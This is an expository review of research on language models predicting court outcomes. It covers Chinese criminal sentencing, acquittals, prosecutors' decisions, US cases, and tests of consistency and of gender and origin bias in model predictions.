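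Suspended sentences raise a similar difficulty. Under the guidelines, the court should weigh the defendant's remorse, the risk of another offence, and the effect on the neighbourhood where the defendant would live. A description of the crime may include none of this information.

A system can find a missing local threshold by searching a legal library, but it needs more of the case file to learn a defendant's income or criminal record. Researchers could measure the effect of these personal details by having one model predict the same prison terms twice, once from the findings of fact alone and once with the defendant's record and personal circumstances added.

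### Room for judges to differ

Judges who agree on the facts and the rules may still impose different prison terms, and no system can predict those differences from the case description. It is unclear how much of the error they account for.

Sentences for injury seem to be more predictable than one might expect. 王 (2020), in *量刑规范性水平的实证检验*, analysed 303,256 judgments and found that starting points and baselines closely matched the guidelines, with slight conflicts over only a few sentencing factors. If other offences are similar, much of the error in predicted terms comes from the systems or their input rather than from unpredictable judges. But the study covers only one offence, and even a judge who follows the guidelines closely may have a range of terms to choose from.

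Sentences for theft depart more clearly from the guidelines. 彭 found that mitigating factors changed prison terms less than aggravating factors did. A system that gives both kinds their full weight under the guidelines would therefore tend to predict terms that are too short for thieves with several mitigating factors. Training on past judgments could correct this, but the system would then copy a practice that the guidelines may not intend.

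Legal scholars also disagree with the courts about how the steps should work. In *量刑的实践及其未来走向*, 周 (2020) objects that courts keep adding time as aggravating factors accumulate. 周 argues that the circumstances of the crime should set an upper limit, and that the offender's personal circumstances should only make small adjustments below it. 周 also argues that deserved punishment is a range, which makes it doubtful that prosecutors can recommend one exact term. The same objection applies to software that returns a single number of months.

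The scoring for the injury model described above allows for this. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 20% of the court's term or within two months, whichever margin is wider. The researchers based the 20% on the sentencing guidelines and the two months on interviews with judges. For an eight-month sentence, any prediction from six to ten months is correct. Chen and colleagues would count ten months as wrong, because it falls in their 9-to-12-month interval and the real term falls in their 6-to-9-month interval. Some of the misses in their results must be harmless in this way, but the published accuracy figures do not show how many.

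### Newer models and the American guidelines

More capable models do better than the older open ones. In *TW-LegalBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest scores on nearly all the judgment prediction measures, particularly for sentencing. But in mainland cases, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 still made sizeable errors. All the causes of error discussed here affect these scores together, so we can't tell from them whether a stronger model mainly needs better rules, fuller facts or more experience of local practice.

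Under the US federal sentencing guidelines, a court calculates an offence level, a number reflecting how serious the crime was, and combines it with the defendant's criminal history to find a recommended range in months. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests whether language models can calculate the exact offence level, not the final sentence, because the guidelines determine the level, while the sentence also depends on the judge's discretion.

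The calculation can take many steps. In one example from the test, a model must calculate a subtotal for each count, combine the subtotals under the grouping rules, and then apply a reduction. The model works with the federal criminal statutes and the sentencing manual for the relevant year, so a wrong answer does not necessarily come from an outdated rule.

The researchers built the test from real federal court files and used a language model to discard those that lacked the facts needed to reconstruct the offence level. This removes another source of error, since the remaining 250 files should contain what the calculation requires. However, a score on this test is weak evidence of how a system would perform on incomplete files.

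A Chinese version could score the statutory range, starting point, baseline and each percentage separately, which would show where a prediction first went wrong. But judgments may not record these intermediate figures. The reasoning in Deng's case gives the range and the mitigating factors but no starting point, baseline or percentage, so experienced judges would have to supply them before anyone could use the case in the test.

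## What the test cases leave out: acquittals, disputed evidence and undecided cases

Most tests of judgment prediction use cases that ended in a conviction, facts that a judge had already settled, and judgments that were public before the model saw the question. None of these conditions holds when a court hears a new case. Several research groups have measured how models perform when a test removes one of them, but only the work on convictions deals with Chinese criminal cases.

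### A system that always convicts

Chinese courts acquit in fewer than 0.1% of public prosecutions, so a program that always predicts "guilty" would get the verdict right in more than 99.9% of cases while missing every acquittal.

A program could be more useful than one that always predicts guilt and still score lower. Suppose courts acquit 100 of 100,000 defendants. Always predicting guilt would be right in 99.9% of cases. A program that recognises half of the acquittals but wrongly clears 1% of the other defendants would be right in 98.95%. It would still be hard to use, because it would clear 1,049 people, of whom the courts acquitted only 50. Accuracy on guilt is therefore almost useless for judging a system in a country with so few acquittals, and researchers have to test acquittals separately.

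Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, built a benchmark for this purpose called LJPIV. They started with convictions from three Chinese collections and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant was no longer guilty. The changes follow three questions that a criminal court asks in order:

1. Does the conduct meet the definition of the offence? In one example, a man without a logging licence fells three cubic metres of eucalyptus, but the crime starts at ten.
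2. Did something justify the conduct? A man stabs his attacker with the attacker's own folding knife.
3. Can the law hold this person responsible? A thief who takes a handbag from a shop customer turns out to be under 16.

Five annotators then compared samples of the rewritten cases with the law and corrected them, over five rounds.

DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model whose training included 27,000 judgment prediction examples, was tested on 560 cases, half of them with innocent defendants. It predicted the right charge in 61% of the guilty cases, which were drawn from CAIL2018, but classified none of the innocent defendants as innocent. Its overall accuracy was therefore 30.5%, while answering "innocent" every time would have scored 50%. Two other legal models scored below 20%.

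General-purpose models did not do much better at first. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-7B, a small open model from 2024, with different instructions and training:

| Method | CAIL2018 cases | ELAM cases | LeCaRD cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the charge | 29.8% | 22.4% | 22.5% |
| Told to consider innocence | 35.2% | 27.2% | 26.3% |
| Asked the three questions in turn | 50.7% | 38.6% | 42.5% |
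| Fine-tuned to give the verdict | 82.7% | 58.2% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the three questions | 87.0% | 68.0% | 56.3% |
| Always "innocent" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning on cases from CAIL2018 raised accuracy less on the other two collections. On LeCaRD, the model fine-tuned to give the verdict had an accuracy of 52.5% but an F1 of only 0.08, as one would expect if it predicted innocence in nearly every case. The training may have shifted the model from mostly predicting guilt to mostly predicting innocence, without teaching it to tell the cases apart.

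The innocent cases are also easier than real ones. Each contains a reason for acquittal that the rewriting model added, often in a single sentence, so a model can succeed by looking for such sentences. Small fine-tuned models showed this weakness in the *PROSE* experiments, accepting bare accusations as proof when no defence was mentioned. Some of the labels are doubtful too. LJPIV treats deaf, mute and blind defendants as innocent, but Article 19 of the Criminal Law only allows courts to reduce or waive punishment for defendants who are both deaf and mute, or blind.

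### Cases that prosecutors dropped

Real cases that ended without a conviction are easier to find at the stage before trial. Chinese prosecutors review each case then and can drop it, which is one reason so few defendants are later acquitted. Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 of these decisions from prosecutors' public websites, dating from January 2014 to March 2026 and covering 190 charges. A model receives the suspect's background, the history of the investigation, the facts and a list of the evidence, and chooses one of four outcomes: prosecute, drop the case for lack of evidence, drop it because the suspect is not criminally liable under the law, or drop it because the crime is too minor to punish.

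The table gives the F1 score for each outcome and the average of the four:

| Model | Prosecute | Lack of evidence | No liability | Too minor to punish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
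| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The high scores for prosecution mean little because the published results imply that prosecutors went ahead in more than four-fifths of the cases. A model that answered "prosecute" every time would score about 0.9 in that column and zero in the next three, and GPT-OSS-20B comes close to doing this.

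Every model had a lower average on this task than on predicting charges, even though it has only four possible answers instead of about 200. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.84 on charges, was fairly good at recognising a lack of evidence. Every model except GPT-OSS-20B was better at recognising a lack of evidence than at recognising that the law imposes no liability or that a crime is too minor to punish.

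In the first of two cases that Gemini got wrong, a county livestock official certified his nephew's sheep farm for a 100,000-yuan subsidy, although it didn't qualify. After two further rounds of investigation, prosecutors concluded that they couldn't prove the official meant to take the money. He denied it and never controlled the funds, and the only direct evidence on a related bribery allegation came from the alleged briber. Gemini had the same evidence but treated the official's role in organising and checking the application as proof of intent.

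In the second case, a driver caused a fatal accident, surrendered to the police, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini identified the crime and the surrender, but treated the mitigating factors only as grounds for a lighter sentence. The prosecutors considered them together with Article 37, which allows a court to waive punishment for a minor crime, and dropped the case. Another prosecutor might reasonably have charged the driver. Low scores on cases involving crimes too minor to punish may therefore partly reflect differences between prosecutors, which no model could predict from the facts.

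The mix of outcomes in the test also differs from that in a prosecutor's office. Lu and colleagues note that prosecutors publish decisions to drop a case far less often than decisions to prosecute. A real caseload would contain more of the outcomes that the models handle badly, so overall accuracy would probably be lower.

### Four attempted remedies

Lu and colleagues tested several common ways of improving the models, including longer reasoning and extra instructions. They used 100 cases, 25 for each outcome, and ran each case eight times. The averages are not comparable with those in the table above, because this set contains far fewer prosecutions.

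Longer reasoning helped with some outcomes and hurt with others. When GPT-5.4 went from no reasoning to a medium amount, its score rose from 0.54 to 0.78 on cases with no liability but fell from 0.45 to 0.38 on crimes too minor to punish. At the highest setting, its average across the four outcomes dropped from 0.58 to 0.41. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did best at its medium setting, where it scored 0.70 on crimes too minor to punish, the highest score on that outcome in the tests that varied the amount of reasoning.

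Adding legal definitions of the four outcomes to the instructions raised the average for four of the five models tested, but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.71 to 0.64. Adding one example of each outcome also helped four of the five, especially Qwen3.6-Max, which had the largest gain, from 0.70 to 0.77.

To test the effect of legal fine-tuning, the researchers compared legal models with general ones of the same size and family on all 4,630 cases. LawLLM-7B averaged 0.21, half the score of the general Qwen2.5-7B. LegalDelta scored about the same as its general counterpart. LegalOne-R1-8B scored higher than Qwen3-8B, at 0.54 to 0.46, but was less accurate, at 72% to 86%. It recognised more of the cases that prosecutors dropped but made more mistakes on those they pursued.

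The last remedy was reinforcement learning with a simple reward: Qwen3-8B earned points for naming the correct outcome in the required format. Each training set had 2,000 cases, and the researchers varied the share of one outcome from 25% to 55%. The table compares the original model with the version trained on the largest share of each outcome:

| Outcome | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
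|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of evidence | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| No liability | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Too minor to punish | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

After training on many cases with too little evidence, the model identified 91% of such cases in the test, but only 8% of the cases it labelled this way actually lacked sufficient evidence. Lu and colleagues explain that a model can earn rewards in training by giving the common answer more often, without learning to judge the evidence. For cases with no liability, the original model so rarely suggested an exemption, such as self-defence or an expired time limit, that there were few correct answers to reward during training.

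Some of the fall in precision probably comes from the training mix. Prosecutions made up a quarter of the balanced training set but more than four-fifths of the test set, so a model that learned the training proportions would drop too many cases. The experiment is good evidence against using this training method on one small model. It doesn't show that training would fail with realistic proportions, or with rewards for reasoning steps, which Lu and colleagues recommend.

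The researchers required a remedy to produce consistent gains across models and outcomes and to end the low scores on the two hardest outcomes, and none did both. A prosecutor's office needs only one model that works, so a gain for Qwen3.6-Max alone could still be useful. But the office would have to test that exact combination of model and instructions, since the same change can make another model worse.

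### Facts that a judge has already settled

Before the trial in the Hunan timber case, a defence lawyer would have had only Deng's account, Shi's account and whatever documents the police found, not the judge's findings.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, examined 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions and found that only 12 used suitable data. Most took the facts from the judgment itself. Medvedeva and McBride argue that these facts are a poor substitute for what people know before the decision, because accounts change during a case, witnesses depart from earlier statements, and judges include only what matters to the legal rules they apply. In their view, such systems sort past judgments by outcome rather than forecast decisions. COHUBICOL makes a similar criticism of much of the field.

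Medvedeva and McBride report an earlier experiment on the European Court of Human Rights in which the best model had an F1 of 0.92 with facts from final judgments, but only 0.64 with facts the court published soon after receiving the complaint. The model was predicting whether a state had violated a right, so the size of the drop may differ for Chinese criminal charges.

For Chinese law, the closest test covers civil disputes. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) introduces LFPBench, a benchmark built from 657 cases of ten kinds, including unpaid wages, leases and inheritance. A model predicts whether the court will grant each of the plaintiff's claims in full, in part or not at all.

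One case depended on when a restaurant left its rented premises. The landlord said the restaurant was still there on 7 July 2023 and owed rent. The tenant submitted a closure request and a chat record to show that it had left on 31 May. The court decided that the tenant hadn't moved out by 7 July and owed rent for June. A model given the court's findings doesn't have to resolve this conflict in the evidence.

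Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of input. A model received the list of evidence, or the evidence together with its own prediction of the facts, or the facts that the court found. It also received the plaintiff's claims each time. The table shows how often it predicted the result of a claim correctly:

| Model | Evidence | Evidence and predicted facts | Court's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
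| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 40.2% |
| Average | 46.7% | 48.2% | 50.5% |

On average, models were 3.7 percentage points less accurate when given the evidence instead of the court's facts. Liu and colleagues report this as a 7.42% decrease, measured relative to the 50.5% accuracy with the court's facts. Having the models predict the facts first recovered 1.4 points, or 38.5% of the loss. Qwen2.5-14B recovered more than two-thirds of its loss, while GPT-4o recovered less than a sixth.

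Even when given the court's facts, these 2024 models were not accurate. Courts granted 38.7% of the claims in full, so always predicting that result would have been right almost as often as the Llama model was. The models' scores fell less than those in the Strasbourg experiment, perhaps only because they were already low.

The four models were less accurate on disputed cases even when they were given the facts as the court found them. Their accuracy with those facts averaged 45.9% when the defendant had submitted evidence and 57.5% when the defendant had not. The court's facts also improved accuracy less in the disputed cases, by 2.3 points compared with 5.9 in the others. One possible reason is that parties who disagree about what happened often also disagree about the law or the amount owed.

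The order of the evidence also affected the models' predictions, though it should not matter. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 1.8% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 18.4% when the defendant's did. The true figure was 17.2%. In a criminal case file, the prosecution's evidence usually comes first and fills most of the pages, so a court would need to check for a similar effect before using a model to read such files.

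LFPBench may understate or overstate the real loss. Its descriptions of the evidence come from published judgments, where a judge has already selected and summarised the material, so the task is easier than reading a raw file. But the summaries also leave out details that the parties and the judge had, especially about recordings and physical objects, which could make the task harder.

A model trained on enough court records might do better. *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning in the Real Court Setting* (2021) presents MSJudge, a model trained on more than 70,000 records of Chinese civil trials, including the courtroom debate. Its micro-F1 of 0.865 is much higher than any accuracy on LFPBench, though the cases and labels differ. This suggests that useful prediction is possible before the judgment, but the courtroom debate takes place too late to help someone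 deciding whether to sue.

### Judgments that a model may have read

Published judgments can become part of a language model's training data. If the same judgments appear in a test, the model may recall the outcome instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. CAIL2018 had been public for about eight years when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Masking the charge in the facts doesn't prevent recall, since a model might identify a case from an unusual combination of places, dates and amounts.

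How much contamination raises the Chinese scores is unclear. Memorised judgments may explain Llama-Taiwan-8B's lead in citing Taiwanese statutes. But the leading models in the judgment-writing test by Hu and colleagues did far better on charges than on the statutes cited in the same judgments. If they had memorised whole judgments, they should have reproduced the citations too. Recall is therefore probably not the main reason for their high charge scores, though this comparison can't rule it out for individual cases.

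The surest way to keep decisions out of a model's training data is to test it on cases decided after its training ends. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case that the US Supreme Court heard argued and decided on the merits in the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term began, so their training data could not have contained the decisions.

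The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment, which lets a system get many votes right without using anything specific to the case. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow, technical grounds.

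If the Court rules unanimously and a model predicts a 6–3 ideological split for the same side, the model gets the winner and six of the nine votes right but wrongly predicts that the case will divide the justices. In a 5–4 case, a model can get eight of the nine votes right and still predict the wrong winner, because changing one vote can reverse the result.

For this reason, Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, treats predicting votes and predicting winners as separate tasks. Feldman also points out that the Court has historically ruled for the petitioner, the party that asks it to review a decision, at least 66% of the time. A model therefore has to do better than always picking the petitioner, much as a model for Chinese cases has to do better than always predicting "guilty", though the petitioner rule leaves far more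 room for improvement.

A specialised system has beaten that rule. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on 15 years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It correctly predicted 82% of case outcomes, compared with 76% for the leading collection of human forecasts, but only 74% of votes, compared with 80%. The six-point lead on outcomes would be only three or four cases in a term with 56 decisions, the number that Feldman counts for the following year.

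These percentages don't show how well models would forecast Chinese criminal trials, where the questions are different and courts nearly always convict. But researchers could use the same method by giving a model the indictment and case file, saving its predictions, and comparing them with the judgment months later. Correctly predicting a conviction would show little, so the useful results would be the prison terms and the cases in which the court changed the prosecutors' charge.

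### What prediction from settled facts is still good for

Researchers have had little incentive to run such slow tests. Feng, Li and Ng (2026) observe in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, a paper on the state of the field, that most research is aimed at better scores on standard datasets, with little attention to the field's long-term progress. The results above support this criticism, since adding innocent defendants or dropped prosecutions to a test exposed failures that years of improvement on CAIL2018 had not revealed. The standard labels don't cover such cases.

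The standard task can reasonably be defended as a test of how well a system applies the law to settled facts. Liu and colleagues divide a trial into two steps, in which the judge first finds the facts and then applies the law to them. Once a judge has found that Deng lied about owning the timber, the judge must still decide the article, the charge and the prison term. A system that helps with this second step should start from settled facts, and a test that supplied raw evidence would measure the wrong skill. Liu and colleagues also mention that predictions could serve judges as a reference and help keep rulings consistent.

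The reply works best for checking a draft sentence, and even there it depends on when the judge writes the facts. The judge may have revised them while working out the ruling, so that the published version fits the outcome more neatly than the first draft did. A fair test would use the draft of the facts from before the judge chose the charge and the prison term. Medvedeva and McBride also say that any system for judges should be tested on the information the judge had before the decision. They oppose such systems altogether, including those that only compare a judge's proposed decision with a prediction, because they think judges should decide independently.

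Prosecutors deciding whether to charge a suspect, and defence lawyers advising on a guilty plea, must judge whether the evidence will hold up in court before the facts are settled. They would need a system tested on case files like theirs, with "not guilty" among the possible answers.

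## Whether the same case gets the same answer

Two defendants who did the same thing in the same circumstances should receive the same sentence. Most tests of judgment prediction can't show whether a system would treat them alike, because they run each case once and average the errors. Suppose a court sentences two such defendants to 24 months each, and two systems predict the terms:

| | First defendant | Second defendant | Average error | Gap between defendants |
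|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 24 months | 24 months | | None |
| Steady system | 30 months | 30 months | 6 months | None |
| Unsteady system | 18 months | 30 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Both systems have a mean absolute error of six months, so they would rank equally on that measure. But if a judge followed the inconsistent system, one of two identical offenders would spend a year longer in prison than the other.

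Researchers can look for such differences by submitting the same text again, rewording the facts without changing their legal meaning, or changing one detail that the law treats as irrelevant, such as by describing Deng, the man convicted in the Hunan timber case, as a woman. The repeat test has to come first. If a model gives Deng 36 months on one run and 30 on the next, a term of 30 months for a female Deng is no evidence that her sex affected the sentence.

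### The same text twice

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely candidate. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same input should produce the same answer. But tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which candidate comes out on top when two are nearly tied, and one changed word can change the rest of the answer.

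*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models answer the same question consistently, using 500 hard questions based on real cases. Each question set out the facts and both parties' arguments and asked who should win. Even at a temperature of 0, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named different winners when given the same question again. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that the least stable models in that study gave inconsistent answers to up to 50% of the questions. Ordinary cases would probably produce fewer reversals, and newer models have replaced all three.

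Steps before the final answer can vary too. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the legal issues in 50 judgments, using settings meant to make its output repeatable (a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed). Two runs agreed with each other about as well as the model agreed with human experts, with an F1 between 73% and 84%. The model was not predicting outcomes, but a system that predicts from such a list would carry this variation into its predictions.

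*LLMs on Trial* gives an idea of how much temperature matters for Chinese sentencing. It changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time and measured how often a model's output changed. Across the 12 models tested at temperatures of both 0 and 1, the output changed in an average of 23% of cases at 0 and 68% at 1. The kinds of detail were the same at both temperatures, so chance probably explains most of the changes in output at 1. The size of the increase varied widely by model. Amazon's Nova Lite rose from 19% to 84%, and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 only from 13% to 28%.

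A court can't always choose the temperature setting. Posner and Saran had to run GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at a temperature of 1 because OpenAI does not let users change it. They ran it 25 times on each of eight versions of an American case, and within each version it reached the same result every time. That is reassuring, but the model only had to choose between the laws of two states, and a prison term in months leaves much more room for small differences. Other settings also matter. In the test on prosecutors' decisions, changing the amount of reasoning raised some of GPT-5.4's scores and lowered others.

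A court could make a system repeatable by storing its first answer, but that answer would still be one of several the system might have given. A judge would learn more by running each case 25 times and seeing how much the predicted terms vary. The system is much more consistent on a case if all 25 predictions fall between 34 and 38 months than if they range from 12 to 60 months.

### The same facts in other words

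One judge might write that Deng "falsely told Shi that he owned timber", and another that Deng "told Shi that he owned timber, although he had none". The two descriptions are legally equivalent. A paraphrase test compares a model's predictions for such pairs, running each wording several times to distinguish random variation from the effect of the wording. A lawyer has to check that the paraphrase preserves every legally relevant fact.

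A model's overall accuracy can stay the same when a request is reworded, even if its answers to individual cases change. Raina and colleagues tried three wordings, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the Strasbourg court about equally often under each, but these totals don't show how many individual cases got a different answer. Liu and colleagues found that changing whose evidence came last can have a large effect, even when no sentence changes.

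In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o different instructions with the same case materials. The model had to decide an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that the commander's aid was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Half of the runs included a precedent that required this proof, which favoured the commander, and the other half included one that didn't. In the role of an appeal judge, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 22 percentage points less often when the precedent favoured the commander.

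The researchers then asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote on the same materials. It predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction whichever precedent it had read, so the effect of the precedent fell from 22 points to about two. Predicting other people's votes is a different task from deciding a case, so the change may not count as inconsistency.

GPT-4o responded differently when it took the role of a legal scholar judging whether the trial court had been correct. This is harder to excuse, because that question should have the same legal answer as the appeal. The precedent affected its answers more in this role, and the commander's character, which had made no clear difference before, now affected them too. Oddly, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the materials presented the commander sympathetically.

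GPT-5 was more consistent in the later experiment. It followed the law in every run, even when Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in a study and instructed it to consider sympathy. These experiments changed the instructions, so they are weaker evidence of how a model would react to two judges' different accounts of the same theft.

### Changing the defendant's sex, origin or wealth

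*LLMs on Trial* is a large substitution test on Chinese criminal cases. The researchers varied 65 attributes of the defendant, victim, lawyers, judge and procedure in 1,100 judgments, which gave 177,100 versions. For example, they stated that the defendant was male, female or non-binary and kept everything else the same. They left out offences for which an attribute matters in law, such as the defendant's occupation in bribery cases. They then asked 16 models, released between January 2024 and January 2025, for a sentence in months.

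The analysis compares each case only with other versions of itself, so differences in seriousness between cases can't distort the result. It measures effects on the logarithm of the prison term, so each effect is roughly a percentage change in the term. The table converts some of these effects into months for a defendant who would otherwise receive three years. A dash means the study found no clear effect.

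| Model | Woman instead of man | Ethnic minority instead of Han | No savings instead of a million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| GLM 4 Flash | +2.1 | −3.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.1 | −3.9 | – |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +4.2 | −4.4 | −1.7 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | +1.5 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| Phi 4 | −1.1 | – | −2.3 |

The paper concludes that models tend to copy the biases of real courts, for example by treating women more leniently, but in its own figures four of these six models gave women longer terms. The effects of origin and occupation were generally small. Defendants from another province got terms less than a month longer from GLM 4 and Phi 4, and about half a month shorter from Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 8B gave unemployed defendants nearly two months less than workers.

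Some individual entries in the table may be due to chance. The researchers tested 96 changes per model and counted an effect if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, so about ten false positives per model are expected. But at a temperature of 0, the 15 models tested had between 12 and 39 effects each, and for 14 of them the number was too high to be explained by chance.

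An extra four months for every woman matters even though the models' average error in the study was 65 months, because it does not cancel out over many defendants, as random errors partly do.

Some of the biases plausibly come from past judgments. In several models, moving the case from a basic-level court to a high court added between one month and three and a half months to a three-year term. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so a model can learn from their judgments that their sentences are longer and apply that pattern to a case that is no more serious. Other biases can't come from the judgments. Gemini Flash 1.5 added 4.6 months when the text stated that the presiding judge had no savings instead of a million yuan, a detail that Chinese judgments don't record. Such a detail stands out, and the model may have treated it as important just because it was included. Real case files might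 therefore trigger less of this kind of bias than the test did.

The more accurate models in the study tended to show more biases. Phi 4, with an average error of 48 months, had 39 biased attributes, while LFM 40B, with an average error of 111 months, had 12. The researchers think that models become more accurate by learning real judicial patterns, including unfair ones. Another explanation is that inconsistent output can hide bias. LFM 40B's output changed in 59% of cases even at a temperature of 0, which makes a steady effect of two or three months hard to detect. A court shouldn't treat a lack of measured bias in an inconsistent model as a sign of fairness.

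Most of the 16 models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. Within that one-year span, newer models were no fairer than older ones, but only a new test could show whether the results apply to the systems of late 2026.

### Adam and Eve in a Czech divorce

Newer models showed a similar problem in family law. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, gave four models several versions of a divorce case under Czech law and asked how the parents should divide the care of their children. In each version, one parent had a serious failing, such as drug use or violence. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2, and each model answered every version 20 times.

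Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a parent who had been violent towards the other parent 27% of the childcare time when the violent parent was named Adam, and 68% when named Eve. With neutral labels, the same two parents received 29% and 30%, so the names accounted for nearly all of the 41-point gap. Repeated answers varied by only about five points, far too little to explain it.

Other gaps in the study are less clear. For a parent who had moved the children to Prague without consent, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Adam 29% and Eve 70%, but it also gave Parent1 34% and Parent2 65%. Much of that gap is probably because the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less. GPT-5 nano gave a violent Eve 22% on average and a violent Adam 2%, but its answers for Eve had a standard deviation of 34 points, so a few unusual runs could have produced much of the difference. The researchers did no significance tests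 and describe their results as preliminary.

### The same case before judges and models

Human judges react to irrelevant details too, and the two papers by Posner and Saran compare them with models on identical cases. The war-crimes appeal comes from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Besides the precedent, it varied the commander, who was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. The table shows how each change affected the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, in percentage points:

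| Change in the case | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favours the commander | +15 | −32 | −22 |
| Commander is unsympathetic | +35 | +1 | −6 |

The 15-point effect of precedent on the judges could be due to chance, as could the effects of sympathy on the students and GPT-4o. The judges therefore showed a clear response only to the commander's character, while GPT-4o and the students showed one only to the precedent. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported the conviction of the sympathetic commander. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run, but only about 40% of the judges did.

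Posner and Saran also ran eight tests on newer models that could read the full court documents, which had been too long for GPT-4o. Three tests showed a sympathy effect like the judges', one showed the reverse, and four, including both tests of Gemini 3 Pro, showed none. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it read summaries. But they also report that those details were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

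*Silicon Formalism*, from November 2026, uses a more ordinary dispute. A woman is severely injured in a car accident while a friend is driving. A court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover all of it, but Kansas law caps it at $250,000, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the designers took to be the state where both people lived. The eight versions varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the two people was more sympathetic.

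GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and the 61 federal judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Sympathy had no clear effect on either. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did so 50% of the time.

The judges' departures from the law followed a pattern. They applied Kansas law, which limits damages, in 31% of decisions, although it was the correct choice in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. They also doubt that all these decisions were errors, because the South Dakota standard lets a court weigh other connections, such as where the accident happened and where the woman received treatment. Counting some of them as correct would narrow the gap between the judges and GPT-5 but not close it. Under the Wyoming rule, which gives courts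 no such discretion, the judges still followed the law only about 77% of the time on average across the four versions. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might do better in a real case.

Posner and Saran argue that following the law more closely doesn't make GPT a better judge. GPT-4o decided like the law students, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. Posner and Saran think good judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an unjust result, and that models don't learn to do this because their training texts mostly give the official account, that judges simply apply the law.

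This argument is stronger for the car accident than for the war-crimes appeal. A judge who avoids a harsh limit on damages can apply the same view to every injured plaintiff, but one who upholds a conviction more readily because the defendant is unpleasant treats two people differently for the same conduct, which is what a substitution test is meant to detect. Remorse could bear on the commander's intent, as the paper concedes, but that is a weak reason for a 35-point difference.

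These experiments also differ from the Chinese one because the model chooses between two outcomes instead of naming a number of months. A slight bias towards a sympathetic person can change the number of months without ever changing which of two outcomes the model chooses. GPT-5's perfect record on the accident case is therefore weak evidence that it would give a man and a woman the same prison term.

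### The same error every time

A system can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 50% on the accident case. It always applied the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Running it again or averaging many runs would have produced the same mistake.

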